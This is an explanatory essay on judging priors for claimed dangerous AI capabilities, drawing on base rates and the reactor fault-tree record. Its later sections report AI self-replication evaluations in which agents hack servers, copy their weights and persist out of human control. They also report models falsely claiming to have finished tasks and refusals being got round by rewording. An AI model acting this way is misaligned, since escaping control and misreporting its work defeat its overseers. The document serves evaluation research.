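# How plausible is a claimed dangerous AI capability? Priors from existing components, precedents and base rates

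## What a prior is, and how it sets the evidence a claim needs

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers regularly claim that some AI system can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks, help a novice grow a virus or copy itself to other machines. People usually have to respond to such a claim before the evidence is complete. How much evidence they should ask for depends on the claim's prior, the statistical term for the probability a person gives a claim before counting the evidence at hand. A claim with a high prior needs modest evidence, while one with a very low prior can need several hundred times as much.

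Priors about AI capabilities come mostly from the record of comparable past cases and from how developed the component abilities are. Many dangerous capabilities require several abilities to work together. To copy itself, an AI system has to find another machine, get into it, move its own files across and start them running. If testers have already seen AI systems do each of those things, the claim that an AI system can copy itself starts out far more believable than a claim about a machine whose parts nobody has built.

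A prior is a subjective probability, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats as a statement of an assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available. This differs from a measured frequency, so two careful people can hold different priors about the same model without either being mistaken. Once they have stated their priors, they can calculate how much evidence each of them should demand.

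### One sentence, three claims

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides claims about the malicious use of AI into three stages, which apply equally well to a claim such as "this model can copy itself to other machines". Plausibility is whether the system can do this even once. Performance is how reliably and cheaply it does it, and with how much help. Observed use is whether it happens outside the laboratory.

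A single successful transfer in a test is enough to show that self-copying is plausible. Performance depends on what share of attempts succeed, what they cost, how much the testers helped and whether the target machine had ordinary defences. Observed use would mean a copy running on a machine without its owner's consent.

Each of these needs its own prior. A model that copies itself reliably, or whose copies have turned up in the wild, must be able to copy itself once, so neither claim can be more probable than plausibility. A laboratory success may make plausibility nearly certain but barely raise the probability of observed use, which depends on who has the model, what they want and what the model tends to do when nobody asks it to copy anything. Guesses about real-world use have a poor record in security. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that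 public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success in fifty runs does not meet that standard, but it is enough to make the capability plausible. Goldstein and Sastry deliberately set an even lower bar for plausibility, under which success at tasks close to the dangerous one can suffice. If a system designs novel harmless chemicals, they think it plausible that it could design harmful ones. They also suggest a safety margin, because further training and better tools often improve a system after its first tests.

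### Bayes' rule, and the ratio a claim needs

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, Laplace independently arrived at this form of the rule from the intuition that the updated odds should be the initial odds times the likelihood ratio.

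Turning the rule around gives the evidence that a claim needs. Call the prior *p* and the confidence somebody wants to reach *t*. Then

required likelihood ratio = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

For 90% confidence, the first bracket is 0.9/0.1, or 9. With a prior of 30%, the second bracket is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the required ratio is 21. With a prior of 0.1%, the second bracket is 999 and the required ratio is 8,991.

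| Prior | Ratio needed for 50% confidence | Ratio needed for 90% | Ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 | 231 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 98,901 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security company, gives a simple way to convert a test's error rate into a ratio. If a test procedure wrongly reports a capability with probability ε, and nearly always detects the capability when it is there, a reproduced positive result carries a ratio of about 1/ε. A ratio of 21 therefore needs a procedure with a false positive rate below about 5%, which a careful laboratory could perhaps manage. A ratio of 9,000 needs a rate below 1 in 9,000.

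Any single test of an AI agent seems unlikely to reach that second figure. A tester may have nudged the agent at a crucial moment, somebody may have left a password in the test environment, or the scoring script may have counted an incomplete copy as a complete one. To show that such mistakes happen less than once in 9,000 runs, a laboratory would have to run its procedure thousands of times on systems known to lack the capability.

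Several tests can supply enough evidence for a claim when one test can't. If the tests are independent, their ratios multiply, so three tests with a ratio of 21 each have a combined ratio of 9,261. But independence is hard to achieve. Three runs with the same scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) on the same misconfigured network share their flaws, so together they may provide little more evidence than one run. Tests by three laboratories that build their own scaffolds and choose their own target machines are much closer to independent.

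### Base rates, and the trouble with choosing one

A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases, and where one exists it is the natural prior. People tend to neglect it when a test result looks impressive. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's daughter Casey, who was screened as a newborn for rare metabolic disorders. She was the first child to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The test detected 99.9% of true cases and had not yet given a false alarm.

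The disorder, however, affects only about one child in 250,000. The three statisticians used the test's record and medical advice to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, which gives the positive result a likelihood ratio of almost 14,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 249,999 gives odds of about 0.056, or a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. The same evidence would have raised a prior of 0.1% above 90%, but this claim remained improbable because its prior was so much lower.

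For Casey, the obvious set of comparable cases was newborns. Statisticians call such a set a reference class. A claim about an AI system usually fits several, and none is obviously right. The claim that a model can copy itself could be grouped with computer worms, programs written to spread from machine to machine, which have done so since the 1980s. It could also be grouped with announcements of new AI abilities, some of which proved weaker when examined, with the long computer tasks that AI agents attempt, or with the dangers people have predicted from new technologies. Each class has its own success rate, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

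The choice of reference class can determine the conclusion. If a test result has a likelihood ratio of 21, someone who started with a prior of 30% should now give the claim a probability of 90%. Someone who started at 1% should be at 17.5%, and someone who started at 0.1% should be at only 2%. These three people can agree on everything about the test and still disagree about the claim, because they chose different reference classes. It is therefore sensible to run the calculation with every defensible reference class and check whether the conclusion changes. People also dispute whether any reference class suits AI at all, most sharply in the case of AI research that speeds itself up.

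Forecasters also have to decide how much weight to give a reference class's base rate. Winkler and colleagues show how to do this for a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject before taking images. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per thousand, and they take that figure as the centre of the prior for the new one. They also assume a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times the old. Together these two assumptions give the prior about as much weight as data from 28 patients. The base rate should get more weight when the old case closely resembles the new one, and AI systems change so quickly that last year's model may be fairly different from this year's.

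### When every attempt has failed

Often the evidence that a model cannot do something, such as copy itself, is that it failed every time testers asked it to. The rule of three is a quick statistical check on how strongly such a record supports that conclusion. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/*n*.

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 520 trials without a success, it is just under 0.6%. For ten trials the approximation is rough, and the exact bound is about 26%. A model that failed ten times might therefore still succeed on one attempt in four, and that rate would not much hinder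 an agent that can retry many times.

Prior knowledge can tighten the bound. In the contrast-agent example, none of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. Using the old agent's record as a prior lowers the corresponding upper figure to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues think analysts should use everything they know and report the whole spread of probabilities, instead of choosing an overly cautious value for each input. Such values can make the result less cautious. For example, using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate lowers Casey's estimated chance of having the disorder from 5.3% to 1.8%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the excess caution also compounds when a calculation combines several such bounds. They are therefore poorly suited to estimating the plausibility of a composite capability.

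A more serious weakness is that the rule bounds the success rate of only one model with one scaffold, one set of prompts and one budget. If any of these changes, the count of trials starts again from zero. Kaur makes the related point that experts who probe a model a hundred times, adapting each probe to the last answer, have run only one trial, because the probes are not independent.

A failure is more informative the more surprising it would be if the model had the capability. In Kaur's illustrative example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of capable models and gives a false alarm on 10% of incapable ones, so one failure cuts the odds of the capability by a factor of 9. If the false-alarm rate is 85% instead, five failures in a row cut the odds by a factor of only about 7.6. To know which sort of procedure they have, testers must first try it on a model known to be capable. Kaur finds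 that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result of this test.

This is partly why negative findings in the field remain so tentative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It also notes that some developers have said they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their own models. Such a statement is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, so a reader who takes it to mean that a model probably has the capability is unknowingly relying on their own prior.

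### What working parts establish

Suppose testers have watched a model rent a server, install software on it and guess a weak password. Each of these is a component, an ability that people can test on its own, and together they should raise the prior on self-copying considerably. The remaining work is engineering, which can still fail, but less often than a search for a new principle that may not exist. There is also less work left, so there are fewer points at which a project could stall. Testers can measure how often each component succeeds, so the prior can rest on numbers and not only on intuition.

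Integration, which means joining the parts so that the whole works without outside help, is a separate problem. An agent that makes a small mistake while installing software may not discover it until four steps later, and then it has to recover. The history of flight shows how much integration can involve. Gliders and petrol engines both existed before 1903, and the Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covered a method of controlling one in the air. Anyone who had counted only wings and engines as the components would have found them all present and overlooked control.

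Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps, as engineers do for reactors, gives a first estimate of the success rate for the whole task, but it covers only the steps that someone has thought to list.

Even when the components work, misuse may be too expensive, or defenders may stop it. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that is expensive and finicky and produces malware no better than what criminals already have. Misusing that system is technically feasible but unlikely. A component that works on a bare test server may also fail on a network where an administrator watches the logs and closes suspicious accounts.

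A prior also has to name the actor, because the same AI capability can bring some actors closer to causing harm than others. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno pictures a ladder leaning towards a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are that actor's money, expertise, materials, access and now AI. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung but supplies no centrifuges, so it brings a private person nowhere near the gate and might bring a state with a nuclear programme somewhat nearer. Musheno concludes that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

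Whether the components were shown in one system or several makes a comparable difference. If one model has shown every component in the same scaffold, integration mostly means getting it to do them in sequence and recover from its errors. An end-to-end test, in which one system performs the whole task, would then take an afternoon, so its absence is a reason for mild suspicion. If the components are scattered, somebody has to combine them, and they may not fit together. For example, one company's model may have found the software flaw and another company's moved the files, while a researcher typed in the server's address by hand. Scattered components can be strong evidence that a skilled team could build such a system, but they are much weaker evidence that any existing model could do the whole task alone. Reports of AI capabilities often treat support for the first claim as support for the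 second.

### Old parts in nearly every invention

A common argument for high priors is that new technologies are combinations of existing ones and the parts of this capability exist, so the capability is probably coming. The first premise is well supported. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the Patent Office assigns to the technologies that make an invention new. It found that 77% of the patents combined at least two codes. The share with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. Roughly 60% of new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had, while new codes became rare after about 1870. *Scientific Creativity*, an article on the psychology of discovery, cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions,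 which found that every one was a combination.

The share of successful inventions that combine old parts is the probability of old parts given success, but the argument depends on the probability of success given old parts. The two can differ greatly. Perpetual-motion machines also consist of existing parts, mostly wheels and weights. If failed projects combine old parts about as often as successful ones do, then "it only combines existing parts" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate. Evidence that these specific parts work, at measured rates, under conditions close to those of the whole should count for more.

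Youn and colleagues also conclude from the patent record that only a small subset of the possible combinations become inventions. The patent classification has about 161,000 codes, which allow some 13 billion pairs alone, while the number of combinations in actual use is about 60% of the number of patents.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record holds only granted patents and so gives no failure rate for combinations that somebody tried. Most of the missing billions are surely combinations that nobody wanted. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), the preprint of the same study, gives the example of an espresso-making toothbrush. It also shows that inventors reuse combinations far more often than a random search would, so they must be choosing what to combine, presumably with some idea of what will work. A capability that well-funded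 teams are deliberately pursuing is therefore not a random draw from 13 billion pairs, and its prior should be well above the raw fraction. Patent data can't show how far above. A record of attempts, including failures, would be a better guide, but such records are thin for AI capabilities.

### Believing a claim and guarding against it

Deciding what to believe about a claim is separate from deciding what to do about it. People often confuse the two, either demanding proof before they will take a precaution or treating a precaution as an admission that the claim is true.

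Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who will lose an amount *L* if bad weather strikes and can avoid that loss by paying *C* beforehand. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while the precaution always costs *C*. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when *pL* exceeds *C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C/L*. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, one should protect at any probability above 10%, even if one doesn't believe the storm will come. Without a forecast, one can use the base rate, the long-run frequency of such weather, as *p*.

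In the case of the self-copying model, suppose that keeping it on an isolated network for a month costs $50,000 and would prevent an escape that does $20 million of damage. These figures are invented, but they give a threshold of 0.25%. Someone with a prior of 30% is at 120 times the threshold and should isolate the model before seeing any test, even though they think it probably can't copy itself. For someone with a prior of 0.1%, the isolation isn't worth $50,000, but a $5,000 version would be worth buying because its threshold is 0.025%.

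The same reasoning determines how much evidence of safety a developer needs before a release. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe and counts an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than a needless delay. To justify release, clean test results must cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would misbehave on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model would misbehave on only one prompt in 10,000, and the acceptable one again half as often, it takes about 92,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

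The *C/L* rule counts only the loss that the precaution would avert, so a measure that works half the time halves *L* and doubles the threshold. The rule is hard to use when *L* is enormous. For a catastrophe the threshold may be one in a million, and nobody can tell a prior of one in a hundred thousand from one in ten million for something that has never happened, so the decision depends on the least reliable number in the calculation. Repeated warnings can also raise the threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the weather model so that people comply less often as false alarms mount up, and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then lie above *C/L*. A laboratory can quietly isolate its own model at a probability of 0.3% and lose only money. If it issued a public alarm at 0.3% every time, more than 99 alarms in 100 would be false, and people would soon stop listening.

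## Reactor accidents estimated from the failure rates of parts

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of accidents at the country's nuclear power plants. Nearly all of that risk came from a core melt, in which the reactor loses its cooling and the uranium fuel melts. Rasmussen could not take a base rate from past melts, because commercial reactors of the water-cooled types he studied had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year.

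His team of about 60 people therefore built an estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves, pipes and operators. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

Earlier figures had much less evidence behind them. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. People often quoted the same number for core melts. Rasmussen's figure for melts was 50 times higher, because his team found that small leaks and ordinary shutdowns were more likely to lead to one than the large pipe breaks that had been the main concern.

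### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a large pipe breaking, and works forwards. The analyst lists the systems that could affect what happens next, in the order they matter. In the study's simplified example these are electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity and the containment building. Each system either works or fails, so the tree splits in two at each one, and four systems give 16 sequences. Many are impossible. None of the other systems can run without power, so the analyst can strike out about half the tree. The probability of a remaining sequence is the probability of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each success or failure that follows.

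This requires a failure probability for every system, but few systems had failed often enough for anyone to measure it. Analysts can estimate it with a fault tree. They start from a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach parts with known failure rates. Junctions called gates connect the levels. At an AND gate, the failure occurs only if every input fails, so the analyst multiplies the inputs' probabilities. At an OR gate, one failed input is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

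Take a cooling system with a main pump, a backup pump and one power supply that feeds both. Suppose each pump fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it, and the power supply on 0.1%. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails:

P(cooling fails) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

The total chance of failure is about 1 in 900, and the power supply accounts for 91% of it. A third pump would hardly help, because the power supply would still fail 1 time in 1,000. A second, independent power supply would reduce the total to about 1 in 10,000. Even if the absolute numbers are rough, the tree shows which improvements to spend money on.

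In one calculation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers a reactor that loses outside power, which happens about 0.2 times a year. A backup system that supplies cooling water then fails with a probability of 0.00015, and the probability that nobody restores outside power within about an hour is 0.2. Multiplying the three numbers gives a frequency of 6 in a million per year for the whole sequence.

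The middle number already accounts for the backup system's dependence on outside power. When outside power is available, the system fails with a probability of 0.00004. Without outside power, its electric pumps rely on diesel generators, and in this design two neighbouring reactors shared a generator that could serve only one of them at a time. If the team had used the 0.00004 figure, their answer would have been nearly four times too low.

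### When parts fail together

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time, independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from its power cable, and both pumps run off the same cable. The cable alone then stops both pumps once in 1,000 times. Adding the chance that they break down separately, 0.9% × 0.9%, gives about 1 in 925, which is about 11 times the figure for independent failures. Testing one pump at a time would not reveal this, since each pump still fails 1% of the time.

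Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team looked hard for it and sometimes found it in unexpected places. In one reactor, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes that could not withstand it. One valve could fail unnoticed, leaving only the other. The team calculated that testing each valve separately every month would make both failing about 20 times less likely.

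Where they had no such detail, they had to guess. They assumed that an earthquake at the limit of a plant's design would disable any given safety system with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Two systems would then fail together once in a million such earthquakes if independent, and once in 1,000 if completely dependent. The team took the geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, with an error factor of 30 in each direction. That range covers almost exactly the span between full independence and full dependence, so the estimate contains essentially no information about how dependent the systems are.

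A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tested the assumption that parts fail independently in March 1975, while the team was finishing its work. Workers using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the sealing foam around electrical cables. The fire spread along the cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to back each other up. Operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the fuel covered with water.

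The team had judged that cable fires were unlikely to cause a large release, partly because design rules required plants to keep cables and equipment apart. After the Browns Ferry fire, they calculated that such fires would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, adding 20% to the risk from all other causes. They concluded that their original judgement still held, but acknowledged that they had analysed only one fire.

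### The verdict on the method and on its error bars

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and urged the regulator to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had raised the figure by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry, but lowered it by treating common-cause failures poorly. Nor could anyone prove that the trees included every important accident.

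But the reviewers were certain that the error range was too narrow, although they couldn't say by how much. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the melt rate was far below the limit set by experience. If he was right, trees are still useful for finding weak points, but they can't justify much more confidence than the operating record does.

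The study's Executive Summary had given a very different impression. It estimated that 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people in an accident roughly once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would hit a US population centre. Lewis and colleagues objected that the summary did not sufficiently emphasise the uncertainties, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of it.

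Analysts closer to the industry accepted part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. But it argued that the central estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, widened the upper error factor on the probabilities for early deaths from 5 to 20.

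The failure rates of the parts were also disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that reactor risk assessments assume plants always meet safety requirements and have no design faults, although plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. The criticism partly applies to WASH-1400. Its component failure rates usually assumed properly designed equipment, but when the team checked a sample, some of the earthquake protection fell short.

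The study's method had done reasonably well wherever anyone could check it. For two reactor systems with enough operating history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predicted failure rates were within about a factor of 2 of the observed ones. A British reliability group had compared predictions with experience for some 50 system elements and found agreement within a factor of 4. But these checks covered individual systems, which fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. Extending that accuracy to a whole reactor assumes that the trees have captured the links between systems.

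### Three Mile Island and the observed rate

*The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 1977) disputed the study's conclusions. Two years later, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity reached the public.

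The study had included the elements of this accident. Its event trees covered relief valves that fail to close again, and it ranked small leaks, transients (disturbances that force a shutdown) and human error among the main contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding.

The accident was also evidence about the rate. American plants had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years by then, so the chance of a melt was about 2% at the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and about 13% at its upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The accident therefore favoured the upper bound by a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, which is substantial for a single event but far from decisive.

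Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's central rate about one core should have melted. Five cores melted in the best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Those five give a rate of about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, five times the central estimate but just inside the upper bound.

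How badly the estimate failed depends on whether the three melts at Fukushima count as one accident or three. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the melts at Fukushima had a common cause, a single tsunami that cut off the power. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents in total, and the chance of at least three is about 8%. Rasmussen's team had judged the risk from tidal waves negligible, reasoning that American coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves anyone could expect.

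The observed rate also depends on which reactors are counted. WASH-1400 did not cover Chernobyl's graphite-moderated design, which is a good reason to exclude that accident when judging the study, but not when estimating the risk from the world's reactors. Including partial melts in early designs, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two French reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, raises the count to eight and the rate to 1 in 2,500 reactor-years, above the study's upper bound. American water-cooled reactors alone had one melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years, which had about a one in five chance of happening at the study's rate.

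Rasmussen's team faced the same choice. Besides the 200 commercial reactor-years, they cited almost 2,000 that included military reactors, with no nuclear accident affecting the public. The larger number made the record look stronger, but it included different kinds of reactor, and the record was of accidents affecting the public, not of core melts. A core can melt without harming anyone outside the plant, so even Three Mile Island would barely have counted against that record.

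The American record alone is compatible with the study's central estimate, but judging by the world record, the estimate seems to have been several times too low. Neither record gives much support to the suggestion that it was 12 times too high. Being wrong by a factor of several is fairly good for a calculation about an event never seen in the reactors studied. But that error is about as large as the study's stated error range, which supports the reviewers' complaint that the range was too narrow.

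### Estimates built from parts elsewhere

Any estimate built from parts depends on whether the trees are complete, the failure rates come from realistic conditions and the parts share causes of failure. Experience can improve knowledge of all three. In a later study of five American plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that years of analysis and operation had revealed new kinds of failure, including links between systems, and new ways to recover from an accident. It still advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Multiplying enough small probabilities can make an estimate arbitrarily small, but at some point an omitted cause becomes more probable than all the listed ones together.

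The same arithmetic applies to a fault tree for a composite capability, such as an AI agent copying itself to other machines, but there correlation between the steps makes success more likely, because every step has to succeed. Correlation makes a reactor less reliable because its backup systems protect it as long as one of them works.

Suppose a task has four steps and an AI system succeeds at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task on 6% of attempts. Now suppose half the targets are easy, with a 90% success rate at every step, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. The average for each step is still 50%, but the system completes the whole task 33% of the time. Multiplying the average success rates therefore understates the capability by a factor of about five.

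Leaving out an accident path makes the estimated probability of a melt too low, because each path adds to the total, but leaving out a step that the AI system must get right makes the estimate of its capability too high. The product of the measured steps can therefore be wrong in either direction, and analysts can treat it as an upper or lower bound only if they know which error is larger.

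## AI agents that copy themselves to other machines

To copy itself to another machine, an AI agent has to transfer its scaffold and the language model's weights, a large file of numbers that other software runs. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both included replication in their early safety policies, but neither company now uses it as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

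Computer worms had already shown that software can copy itself, but a worm's author works out in advance how it will get into a machine and what it will do there. It was unclear whether an AI model could work out those steps itself, transfer its weights, which may exceed 100 gigabytes, and get them running on unfamiliar hardware.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. The team had built agents around two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), one from Meta and one from Alibaba. When instructed to replicate, the agent using Meta's model produced a live, separate copy in 50% of trials, and the agent using Alibaba's did so in 90%. In March 2025 the team reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had replicated themselves, including some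 small enough to run on a personal computer.

In all these trials the agent already had access to the machine that would hold the copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the success rate of one 32-billion-parameter model under these conditions at 70%. (Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, so their count measures a model's size.)

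Online critics said the agents had done little more than copy files, start programs and check for errors, and one complained that they had ready-made scripts to run. Others found gaps in the statistics or pointed out that ordinary computer viruses replicate too. The critics were mostly right that the task was easy, but the agents did have to carry out several steps in order and recover from mistakes without help, which is a modest kind of integration. The experiments therefore established one part of self-copying quite well, but they didn't show whether an agent could break into a machine, pay for one, or get its weights out of a guarded company network.

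### A fault tree for replication

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, sets out what else an agent would need. The institute adapted the fault tree that engineers use for reactors, putting successful replication at the top instead of a failure. Below it are four abilities that the institute considered necessary: obtaining the agent's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and persisting there without coming back under human control. The institute divided these further into 20 families of tests with 86 tasks in all. In one, the agent signs up for a cloud-computing account on a simulated website. In another, it has to install a copy of itself that can install a further copy.

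The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when given the hardest version of each. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they had trouble getting weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that kept running. None of them passed an identity check of the kind banks use, which would have required faking an ID card and a matching photograph.

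In these results, a model gets credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ chance of at least one success in ten. That chance reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%, so a model could pass a task family while failing 93% of its attempts. The standard is fair for an agent that can retry easily, but less so when a failed attempt gets the agent's account closed. It is also weak evidence of whether the agent could complete twenty such tasks in a row.

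The *RepliBench* paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

### Why failing a part counts for more than passing

A model that can't perform every task probably can't replicate, at least if the tree is right, but the institute did not claim that a model that passed them all could.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 95% of the systems able to replicate would pass every component test, and that 40% of those unable to replicate would also pass, because they can do each part but can't combine them. Passing every test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and raises a 30% prior to about 50%. Failing at least one test has a ratio of 0.05/0.60, or one-twelfth, and lowers the same prior to about 3%.

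That second result holds only if the failed component is necessary, and passing the identity check turned out not to be. An agent needs false identity documents only if it opens an account and pays for a server. If it breaks into somebody else's server instead, it can skip the whole branch of the tree that deals with money, and within 13 months agents were doing this in tests. The institute had drawn an AND gate where the tree needed an OR gate, because either route gets the agent a server.

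The other assumption is that the model tried. Testers at the institute saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, and others notice that an environment was simulated and refuse to continue. If 30% of capable models would fail a test for such reasons, rather than 5%, and 60% of incapable models would still fail, the likelihood ratio for a failure rises from one-twelfth to one-half. A failure then lowers the 30% prior only to about 18%.

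### The whole task in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the end-to-end test in 2026. They put a web application with one deliberate security flaw on a machine, gave an agent the machine's address and told it to break in and install a copy. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details, take full control of the machine, transfer the weights and scaffold to it and start the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The researchers recorded eight milestones along the way, and no human helped once a run had begun.

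The targets were easy. Each flaw was a simple case of a common type, the machines had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each application stored login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The machines also had the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that large models run on.

| Model | Release | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
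|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
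| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The success rates that Air and colleagues emphasise leave out runs in which the model refused. This is right for a claim about capability, because rewording the request often got round a refusal and anyone can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4 would comply with such a request as it stands, and its rate there is less than half as high.

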